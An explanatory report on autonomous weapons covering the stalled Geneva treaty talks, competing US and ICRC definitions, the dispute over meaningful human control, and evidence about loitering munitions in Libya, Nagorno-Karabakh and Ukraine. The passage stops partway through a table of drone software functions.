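# Autonomous weapons on the battlefield while treaty talks continued

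## The Geneva talks and the basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss such weapons in Geneva and have met there since 2014, but as of 2026 they have no treaty. During that time, armed forces in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine have used drones and loitering munitions (expendable aircraft that wait over an area until they find a target, then destroy it by crashing into it) with growing autonomy. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software that proposes targets for people to approve. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls the deployment of increasingly autonomous weapons "a fact of contemporary conflicts".

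Some observers think the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield has made a ban impossible to achieve, and some suspect that certain governments slowed the talks to bring this about. The case also matters to people who want international limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day), because it may show how soon states would have to agree on such limits.

These arguments all depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition includes landmines and the radar-guided guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Armed forces had both long before 2013, so autonomous weapons already existed when diplomats took up the subject. According to the ICRC, militaries today typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. The ICRC worries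 that armed forces are now loosening those limits by adding AI to targeting, developing swarms, and using the weapons against more kinds of targets and in more situations.

### Two definitions

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued the first major update in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original directive, examined the update in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

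The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means singling out a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means attacking. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version dropped the word "human". The change made little difference, since the new version's glossary defines an operator as a person.

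The ICRC's definition is nearly the same, but it also describes how the weapon works. After activation, sensors measure heat, movement, shape, sound or a radar signal. The weapon compares those readings with a generalized "target profile", for instance the shape and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and attacks if they match. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly whom or what the weapon will strike, or when or where. None of this requires AI. The ICRC describes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because a pressure plate is a sensor, whereas the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

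The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. It also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets but leave a person to approve the attack.

### The steps of an attack

Both definitions are easier to apply if one breaks an attack into steps and asks who or what carries out each one. The example in the table is a drone that hunts tanks.

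| Step | What it involves | What it looks like when a machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Covering an area with sensors | The drone flies a search pattern on autopilot |
| Detect | Noticing that something is there | Software marks a warm, moving object |
| Identify | Working out what it is | Software labels the object a tank |
| Select | Singling out this object for attack | The drone picks the tank because it fits a stored profile |
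| Approve | Giving permission to attack | No equivalent: the step disappears, or moves back to the moment of activation |
| Strike | Delivering the force | The drone steers itself into the tank |
| Abort | Calling the attack off | The drone breaks away if it loses the target or leaves its permitted area |

A manufacturer can automate many of a weapon's functions without making the weapon autonomous. The Pentagon classifies a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and use terminal guidance, which is software that steers a drone through the final part of its flight. A mine, by contrast, has no search function and little or no software, but it explodes without anyone's approval.

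Autonomy therefore describes individual steps in a machine's operation, not the whole machine. A crew can also change a machine's category by switching modes, and the Pentagon's policy provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. An investigator who recovers a drone's wreckage may be able to establish what its software could do, but will find it much harder to establish which mode the crew had switched on.

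The same homing missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how its crew uses it. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when no one is steering them. The Pentagon still classes them as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the crew chose. If the crew fired the same missile into an area to hit whatever ship it came across, the missile would be working as an autonomous weapon.

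The idea of a target group is also difficult to apply. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander chose those tanks, but to hunt them down one by one, the swarm must now identify without human input which vehicles belonged to the formation. Tan argues that this arguably breaks the chain of human judgment. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

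*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones, because target selection increasingly happens there. The argument has force, since inspecting a drone will reveal nothing useful if a central program picks the target and the drone only flies to it. But the proposal is broad. It would cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and on a broad reading that includes intelligence tools even when a person reviews every suggestion they make.

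Loose terms cause confusion even in specialist writing. The same CSIS paper says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, and some pages later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Both statements may be defensible if the first refers to every step from planning to strike and the second only to the last few, but a reader who saw only one of them would be misled.

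### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists and officers usually describe the human role with three phrases about a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that particular attack. For example, a pilot watches video from an armed drone and software draws a box around a truck, but the drone does not fire unless the pilot presses the button.

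A weapon with a human on the loop attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. For example, when a warship's crew sets its close-in gun to automatic, the gun tracks and fires at incoming missiles, and a sailor at a console can halt it. The Pentagon calls such a weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, and its designers must enable the operator to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

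When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. For example, the soldiers who buried a mine may be hundreds of kilometres away when someone steps on it.

These phrases are handy, but they describe only whether a person has a formal chance to act, not whether the person could use it well. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers ten kilometres in about 33 seconds, so the sailor at the console has only that long to notice a mistake, be sure of it and react. The in-the-loop case has a similar weakness, because a person who approves a machine's suggestions within seconds, with no independent information, meets the definition just as well as one who studies each target for an hour. Diplomats have therefore argued more about the quality of human control than about whether a person is in the loop.

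### Why states dispute "meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase refers to a standard for how much a person must know, decide and be able to stop when a weapon uses force. In a report on an expert meeting, ICRC staff (2021) noted broad agreement that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over weapons, but said it was less clear what type of control and how much.

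The choice of adjective follows political lines. The Pentagon requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which avoids the word "control". The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, has collected other versions. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The British defence ministry accepts "meaningful human control" but says this comes through "context-appropriate human involvement". In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, told the expert group in Geneva that they wanted "meaningful human control".

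US diplomats defended the vagueness in a 2016 statement that Tan cites, saying they had left the standard open on purpose because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. This is partly reasonable. A gun that fires at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town, and a rule strict enough for the drone could prevent a ship from using the gun to defend itself. But a standard that depends entirely on context is very hard to breach. A government can endorse it without giving anything up, and no outsider can show that a given weapon falls short.

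The difference in wording reflects a disagreement about when humans must exercise control. The American standard applies to autonomous weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones, so the judgment it requires can come before activation, in the design, the testing and the decision to launch. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, by contrast, argues that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control during use. On this view, the user must understand both the weapon and its surroundings, and designers may have to slow the weapon enough for a person to follow it.

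The ICRC bases its strict position on existing law. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and to take precautions. Those duties fall on people, who cannot hand them over to a machine. But the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will set it off, so the user must assess, at activation, the legality of every strike the weapon might make while it is active. A commander can do that honestly only if few strikes are possible, which requires tight limits on targets, area and duration. The ICRC concludes that weapons with effects no one can sufficiently predict or explain should be illegal, and so should autonomous weapons that target people. A person's status as a fighter, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender can change between activation and strike, and no stored profile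 will reliably capture it.

This argument relies on the ICRC's view that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins and about whether several strikes by one weapon are one attack or many. Someone who says the attack begins later, when the weapon picks its target, would have to explain how a person could make the legal assessment at that point.

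The two positions are closer in content than the dispute over adjectives suggests. The Pentagon also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. The two sides differ mainly over who sets the limits and whether outsiders can enforce them.

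The United States limits autonomous weapons through an internal review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before it enters service. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles are exempt if they fire only at objects. The exemption for systems that protect uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it had made an armed robot dog easier to develop. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that target people, but none of the exemptions lets a lethal weapon of that kind skip the senior review.

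Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through it. Tan interprets the policy to mean that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Tan knows of no report to the contrary, but adds that the department has never said so directly. The rules may also be changing. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for a new review every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to the defense secretary that a hurried revision that weakened the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The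 definitions quoted above come from the January 2023 version of the directive.

### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty of 1980. The Convention contains mostly general provisions, and the prohibitions and restrictions are in attached protocols. The five protocols cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, explosives left behind after a war, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. New rules on autonomous weapons could take the form of a sixth protocol, which would bind only the states that accepted it.

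The Convention's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. One government can therefore block a text that all the others support, or let it through only after removing whatever it dislikes. Defenders of the rule say that a treaty without the main military powers would leave out the states most likely to build the weapons, and that those powers attend because nobody can outvote them. Both descriptions are accurate, which is why the choice of forum has been as contentious as the content. The UN General Assembly, which needs only a majority, passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but its resolutions do not bind states.

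A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems ("the expert group") does the main work. It is more a meeting of government delegations than a panel of scientists. All parties can take part, and the ICRC and campaign organisations also attend. It too works by consensus. It reports to the yearly meeting of the parties or to the review conference, a larger gathering held about every five years, and only those bodies can authorise negotiations.

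Austria, Brazil, Mexico and many other states want legally binding rules. The United States prefers non-binding ones, and Russia says existing law covers these weapons, the legal news service Jurist reported from Geneva.

### The talks from 2013 to 2025

The decision to hold talks came in 2013 and the first meeting in 2014, so accounts differ on when the process began. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapons* uses the earlier date, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic uses the later one.

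- November 2013: the parties to the Convention instruct their chairperson to convene a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons.
- May 2014: the first informal meeting takes place in Geneva and lasts four days. Two more follow, in 2015 and 2016.
- December 2016: the Convention's fifth review conference sets up the formal expert group, which holds its first session in November 2017.
- November 2019: the parties endorse eleven guiding principles. Among other things these affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that responsibility stays with human beings. They are not binding.
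- December 2021: the sixth review conference ends without agreement on a mandate to negotiate. The expert group continues its discussions.
- November 2023: the parties ask the expert group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument, without deciding whether that instrument will be binding. They want the work finished by the review conference of 2026, and preferably before the end of 2025.

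The United Nations proposed a faster schedule in its 2023 New Agenda for Peace, which called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. At the end of 2025 the expert group was still discussing a draft, including how to define the weapons it would cover. Tan names disagreement over definitions as one reason the goal was not met.

Delegates who began by exchanging views were working on treaty-like language ten years later. But no mandate in those years authorised them to negotiate a treaty, and under the consensus rule any single party could block one that did. In 2023 the Harvard clinic counted ten countries that were investing heavily in autonomous weapons and had consistently resisted talks on a binding instrument, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. In November 2026 the seventh review conference gave the expert group two more years.

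## Loitering munitions in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

Two wars in 2020 drew public and military attention to loitering munitions. In Libya, Turkish-backed forces used a small Turkish drone that soon became known as possibly the first weapon to hunt people without human control. In Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory Armenia and Azerbaijan had fought over before, Azerbaijan used Israeli loitering munitions against Armenian radars, vehicles and troops. Some of these weapons may have been able to choose their own targets, but there is no public proof that any did so in either war.

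### Missiles, drones and mines

Like a missile, a loitering munition can strike only once. The main difference is that a homing missile can search only briefly and over a small area, whereas a loitering munition can circle for minutes or hours while its crew or its software looks for a target. As Bode and Watts explain in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), the crew can therefore launch it without knowing exactly where or when it will strike. The crew can often also call off the attack late.

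An armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper releases its missiles and flies home, but it is far more expensive than a small loitering munition. Some versions of the Reaper cost about $32 million, and each Hellfire missile costs roughly $140,000, including support and spare parts. A Switchblade 300, an American loitering munition small enough for a soldier to carry, probably costs about $50,000. Good sensors and protection against jamming can make a loitering munition much more expensive, but the small ones are cheap enough for an infantry platoon to have its own.

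A mine also waits for a target, but it stays where soldiers put it, possibly for years. A loitering munition's effects are harder to foresee because it moves around, but easier to foresee in that it runs out of fuel or battery power within hours.

None of this settles who chooses the target, and the answer varies from one model to another.

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air defence radars. Before launch, the crew sets an area to patrol and the radar frequencies to look for. The Harpy flies there by itself, scans for a matching signal and dives on the source. If the enemy switches the radar off, the Harpy breaks off its attack and resumes circling. The crew decides to attack radars in a given area and period, but the Harpy's seeker selects the specific radar. The Harpy therefore meets both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions of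 an autonomous weapon, and IAI advertises it as a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon". However, IAI developed a data link in the early 2000s that lets an operator designate targets remotely, and it is unclear whether any armed force has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

IAI unveiled the Harop in 2009. It too flies to a holding area by itself, but its camera sends video to an operator. According to IAI, the operator directs the Harop to the target area, picks a target on the video image and orders the attack. The Harop then tracks the target and dives, and the operator can still abort and try again with the same aircraft. IAI later combined the two designs in the Mini Harpy of 2019. It can reportedly attack radars without an operator's help but needs an operator's guidance to hit anything that gives off no signal (Watts and Bode, 2023, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions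 Catalogue (v.1)*).

The Kargu-2, from the Turkish company STM, is a four-rotor drone that a single soldier can carry. Its software uses machine learning to sort objects in its camera images into classes such as people and vehicles. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) as an anti-personnel weapon that can select and attack people based on this classification.

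| | Harpy | Harop | Kargu-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 114 to 130 kg (sources differ) | 135 kg | 7 kg |
| Range | 200 km | 200 km | 10 km |
| Time in the air | 9 hours | 9 hours | 30 minutes |
| How it finds targets | Radio-frequency seeker | Camera; some analysts say it also homes on radar signals | Camera and object classification |
| Main targets | Radars | Radars and other military equipment | People and light vehicles |
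| Who selects the target, according to the maker | The weapon | The operator | The operator (since 2021; earlier advertising included an autonomous mode) |

The type of target matters as much as the degree of autonomy. A radar signal is a much more reliable sign of a military target than the shape of a person. Kallenborn, the analyst who commented on the Pentagon's 2023 directive, told The Verge that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but that image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the interview. A Harpy can still hit the wrong radar, or hurt people near the right one.

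### A catalogue of 24 systems

Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, catalogued 24 models of loitering munition to find out how much autonomy these weapons already had. The models came from manufacturers in ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States, and at least 16 states had acquired them. The researchers deliberately included long-established producers, newer ones such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons with a combat record. They also kept a few models that never entered service. They left out Iranian weapons, partly because data were scarce, and did not study use by non-state groups.

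Bode and Watts gathered brochures, government press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts on each model. Where they could, they relied on manufacturers and defence ministries before turning to the press. They described, without assigning scores, how each weapon navigates, whether it can recognise or track targets, and what its operator does. They did not test any of the weapons or watch them in operation.

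Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertised most of the 24 models as having a human in the loop. Most also had a function for aborting an attack. All appeared to have some automated navigation, and at least eight appeared to have software for recognising targets or objects. The researchers found references to AI for only two, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. They concluded that people still approved individual strikes in most cases, but that the weapons appeared to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without that approval.

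The first of three concerns about loitering munitions is uncertainty about when and where force will be used and how much control an operator really has. An operator close to the fighting may have little time to question a target that the software suggests, and people tend to trust machines too readily under pressure. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one person can control ten of its Warmate munitions at once, which would leave even less time for each. The evidence for this concern comes largely from research on other systems, such as the American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. It makes the problem plausible for loitering munitions but does not show how often it occurs.

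Bode and Watts's second concern is the use of these weapons against people and in populated areas. Fourteen of the 24 models can carry a fragmentation warhead, which scatters metal to kill or wound people. In a later summary, Bode and Watts write that manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 for use in populated areas. This is a change from the earliest loitering munitions, which were large weapons for destroying radars.

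The third concern is that a weapon with a long range and endurance might strike anywhere within a wide area. This holds for a weapon that searches for its own targets, but it is less convincing for a Harop whose operator chooses each target on a screen, because its range then has little bearing on how predictable its strike will be. Defenders of loitering munitions argue that the extra time in the air helps crews tell fighters from civilians, which a mortar crew cannot do once it has fired. Bode and Watts reply that a sensor-based weapon relies on more general decisions about targets and leaves the location of the strike uncertain. Either argument can be right, depending on whether the crew uses the extra time to observe the target or lets the software decide what to strike.

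The catalogue has limits, most of which Bode and Watts acknowledge. Manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy to impress buyers and play it down under United Nations scrutiny. The sample is also not random, so 14 out of 24 does not mean that 58 percent of the loitering munitions in service can carry such warheads. Above all, public sources do not show what orders crews receive, which is inconvenient for both campaigners and manufacturers. Although Bode and Watts worked with the campaign group Article 36 and call for a binding treaty, they write: "We cannot claim to know whether these capabilities are used in practice".

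### Libya and paragraph 63

In April 2019, forces under Khalifa Haftar, a general who controlled much of eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-backed Government of National Accord. Turkey armed the government, while the United Arab Emirates supplied Haftar and Russian private fighters joined his side. A UN arms embargo was in force throughout, and a panel of six experts monitored it for the Security Council.

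The claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people in Libya rests mainly on paragraph 63 of the UN's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The paragraph describes an offensive the government announced on 27 March 2020. Turkish frigates and air defence guns shielded the advancing troops from Haftar's aircraft. Intelligence from intercepted signals and surveillance drones guided the campaign, and long-range guns and rocket launchers shelled Haftar's tanks and artillery.

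The Panel says that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It says the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and calls this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The passage became world news about two months after the report's date. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said the attack, "if confirmed", would probably be the first known killing by an autonomous weapon based on machine learning. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, left out that condition in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* and said the report had revealed that such weapons "have been used".

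The Panel's paragraph does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked the convoys autonomously. The word "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone with a remote pilot attacked them. The Panel also does not say that anyone had switched the Kargu-2 to an autonomous mode. The date of the attack is uncertain too. Bode and Watts place it in March 2020, but the Panel gives 27 March only as the start of the offensive and says the attacks followed. It lists the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya as a violation it identified on 27 May.

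The Panel also does not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. In context, the "significant casualties" mentioned in the next paragraph of its report refer to Pantsir air defence systems, which the previous sentence names, though The Verge took the phrase to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. Deaths among the retreating troops are likely, given the heavy fire, but artillery, armed drones and loitering munitions were all used in the offensive, and the report does not connect any death to a particular weapon.

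The Panel's statement about programming is the strongest evidence in the paragraph, but it could describe several kinds of weapon. A drone might fly to coordinates a person has entered and explode there, a function that STM advertised in 2018. It might use terminal guidance to keep following a truck the operator has already chosen, even if the radio link fails. Or it might search an area and pick a target by itself, and only this last kind is an autonomous weapon. The word "find" suggests that the Panel meant this kind, but the Panel does not explain how the drones found anything.

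Even a drone with the necessary software may have had a person steering it throughout, because a weapon that does not require a data link can still use one. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", Kallenborn told The Verge. Evidence that could settle this includes the drone's own records, testimony from its crew or intercepted radio traffic. The French defence blog Theatrum Belli argued that without such intercepts, it was hard to see how anyone could say the drones had operated fully autonomously.

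The Panel had some reason to withhold its evidence, because it relied partly on confidential military sources for this part of its report. It also lists UN reporting, published analyses and social media commentary. But the paragraph has no separate footnote for the statement about programming, so readers cannot judge how well informed it was. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, thought it showed only that the Kargu-2 could work that way. McDonald's reading is closer to what the Panel wrote.

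Nasu thought the argument over whether a robot had killed someone in Libya distracted from legal questions that would exist either way. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are not lawful targets, and a retreating force is likely to include some. Image-recognition software might detect that a soldier has dropped a rifle, but it may well miss that someone is unconscious or has internal injuries. A commander who used a drone knowing that it could not spare such people might in effect be ordering that no prisoners be taken, which is illegal.

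The Kargu-2 was probably not the only loitering munition in the country. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya also listed a Harpy, dated 6 April 2020, among the weapons transferred to the government side. The Harpy fits the definition of an autonomous weapon more clearly than the Turkish Kargu-2, but public debate concentrated on the Kargu-2.

### STM's changing account

STM and Turkish officials rejected the Panel's account. Özgür Güleryüz, the head of STM, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". He acknowledged that its AI could tell people, animals and vehicles apart, but said the company used autonomy mostly for navigation. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for issuing the final order to attack, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*.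 His statement addressed Turkish practice in general and did not show who had operated the drones in Libya, or how.

In 2018, before the Panel's report appeared, STM advertised the Kargu as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and called it an autonomous attack drone. Later brochures limited autonomy to navigation and said that an operator carried out the strike. Bode and Watts think that STM changed its wording, probably because of the report, but did not change the technology. This is the most likely explanation, but it does not make the earlier brochures reliable, since STM wanted to impress buyers in 2018, just as it wanted to protect its reputation in 2021.

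By 2026 STM was again promoting autonomy and no longer treated autonomous attack as something to deny. On May 20, during a Turkish military exercise, one operator launched 20 Kargus with live warheads. STM (2026) says that the swarm detected and classified targets by itself and shared them among the drones, and Güleryüz called this the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". The company also says that its swarm drones can tell personnel from vehicles and attack whichever suits their warhead. Its announcement calls the targets "designated", so it is unclear how much a person had chosen in advance. The swarm software is newer than the drones in Libya, so the exercise is not evidence of what those drones did.

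### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

The war between Armenia and Azerbaijan lasted from 27 September to 10 November 2020. Armenia used loitering munitions of its own design, apparently to little effect. Azerbaijan had three Israeli models. Bode and Watts took their estimates of Azerbaijan's stocks from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Munition | Estimated stock | Range and time in the air | Evidence of use in 2020 |
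|---|---|---|---|
| Harop | 50 | 200 km, 9 hours | Video that appears to show a strike on an air defence radar; praise from an Azerbaijani government adviser |
| Orbiter 1K | 80 | 100 km, 2.5 hours | Footage that appears to show a crashed aircraft and a strike on an artillery position |
| SkyStriker | 100 | 100 km, 1 to 2 hours | Unconfirmed media reports; three crashed aircraft that Armenian forces captured |

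These estimates cover what Azerbaijan had bought, not what it fired. At first its forces seem to have aimed loitering munitions mainly at radars and missile launchers. Later they attacked artillery, armoured vehicles, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. Fighting reached populated areas, but it is uncertain whether loitering munitions were used there.

In the best-known operation, Azerbaijan reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian air defences as decoys. When the Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed their positions, and Harops dived on the radars. The analyst Joël Postma, whom Bode and Watts quote, writes that the Harop picked up the radar signal and flew into the target. If so, it may have selected the target by itself, as a Harpy does. However, IAI's description of the Harop implies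 that an operator saw the radar on video and chose it.

The strike meets the definition of autonomous weapon use in only one of the two versions, and the public evidence does not show which version is correct. Even in the more autonomous version, the target was a military radar. Armed forces have long used autonomous weapons against radars, so the strike would not be a new step towards weapons that seek out people.

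The manufacturers of the SkyStriker and the Orbiter 1K also describe a person in control, though in confusing language. Elbit Systems calls the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and in the same sentence says that it attacks "operator-designated targets". A company official said that choosing a target was "really just dragging an icon on the screen". The operator can reportedly abort the attack until two seconds before impact. Early press coverage of the Orbiter 1K, by contrast, described it as able to scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently.

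Armenia lost about 4,000 soldiers, along with tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, artillery, rocket launchers, air defence systems, radars and trucks. Open-source analysts at Oryx documented many of the equipment losses. Bode and Watts think drones and loitering munitions probably caused some of the deaths, but they could not establish how many or match the destroyed equipment to particular loitering munitions.

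Azerbaijan also flew the Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted Turkish armed drone whose attacks on tanks and air defences attracted much of the press attention. No reliable figure separates the damage it did from the damage done by loitering munitions. The Azerbaijani defence ministry posted strike videos every day and showed them on large screens in Baku. The videos probably made air strikes look more important than attacks that nobody filmed, such as ordinary artillery fire.

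Claims that a robot had killed people in this conflict predate the 2020 war. In April 2016, during an earlier round of fighting, an Armenian defence ministry spokesman said that a Harop had hit a bus and killed seven military volunteers. Time magazine later raised the possibility that they were the first people "to be killed by a killer robot". Human control seems more likely, because a bus does not emit air defence radar signals and an operator would probably have had to find it with the camera.

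### Autonomy and the demand for cheap aircraft

The military explanation for the results of both wars would barely change if operators had approved every strike. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya attributed the government's success in western Libya to Turkish air defences, jamming, intelligence, military advice and artillery, as well as to air attacks. Haftar's troops had no training against the new weapons, and his side had not linked its Pantsirs into a wider air defence network. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan benefited from expendable aircraft that could wait near an air defence site. An army can have all of these advantages while a person chooses its targets.

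Loitering munitions in Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh could fly to an area and circle there without constant steering by a pilot, and many could follow a chosen target by themselves. These functions save effort and make it easier for one person to handle several aircraft, but they do not make a weapon autonomous.

The demand for cheap strike aircraft is much easier to document. Bode and Watts cite an estimate by the analyst Dan Gettinger that the number of states producing loitering munitions rose from about ten in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022. Two wars in 2020 cannot account for all of that growth, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 probably added to it. STM says it has exported the Kargu to 15 countries. These figures do not show whether buyers want weapons that choose their own targets or simply want to hit a tank from several kilometres away for less than the price of a missile.

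The chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade loitering munition, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". An army that buys loitering munitions because they are cheap, and has a person approve every strike, might later need only new software to let the weapons strike without approval.

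## Drones in Ukraine that complete attacks without an operator

Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have both fitted attack drones with software that can finish a strike after the pilot loses contact. By late 2026, Ukrainian units routinely used this software for strikes on targets a person had already picked. Ukrainian crews had also flown more than a hundred missions with small groups of drones that divided the work of an attack among themselves, though a person still gave permission to strike.

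Several reports describe drones that also chose their own targets, in a Ukrainian test in 2024, a Russian strike that killed three civilians in July 2026, and Russian attacks on Kyiv in December 2026. The July case has the best evidence because investigators recovered the drone's software, but they cannot tell from the software alone what a person had decided before launch. Neither army has been proven to use such drones regularly.

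### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

The typical attack drone in this war is a small quadcopter carrying explosives. A pilot steers it by radio while watching live video from its camera, so soldiers call it a first-person-view (FPV) drone. If the radio link fails near the end of the flight, the pilot can no longer steer, and the drone will probably miss unless it can finish the attack alone.

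Both armies jam the link between drone and pilot by transmitting strong signals on the frequencies the drones use. Kateryna Bondar describes two Russian methods in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025). Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with their own generators cover much wider areas. A portable jammer therefore takes effect during the drone's final approach. A pilot who sees a tank clearly from 500 metres may lose the picture at 250, but the drone can continue without the pilot if its software has locked on to the tank by then.

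Crews also lose the link when hills or buildings block the radio signal. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has already left.

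An alternative to autonomy is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable that it trails behind it. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video, no jammer can affect it, and the pilot stays in control until impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), both armies ran into problems with self-guiding drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic ones instead. Jamming thus creates demand for any drone that works without radio, whether or not it is autonomous.

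A shortage of people also makes autonomy attractive. The Ukrainian officials Bondar interviewed want to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has far more of them. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice.

### Steering, recognising and choosing

Manufacturers and journalists use the word "autonomous" for at least four functions, and only the last one in the table makes a drone an autonomous weapon system.

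| Function | What the software does | Who chooses the target | Autonomous weapon system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Finds the way without satellite signals, for example by comparing camera images with stored maps | A person, usually before launch | No |
| Terminal guidance | Follows a chosen object and steers the drone into it | A person, usually during the flight | No |
| Target recognition | Marks objects in the camera image and labels them | A person, if the pilot must confirm | Not by itself |
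| Target choice | Picks an object that fits its instructions and attacks it | The software | Yes |

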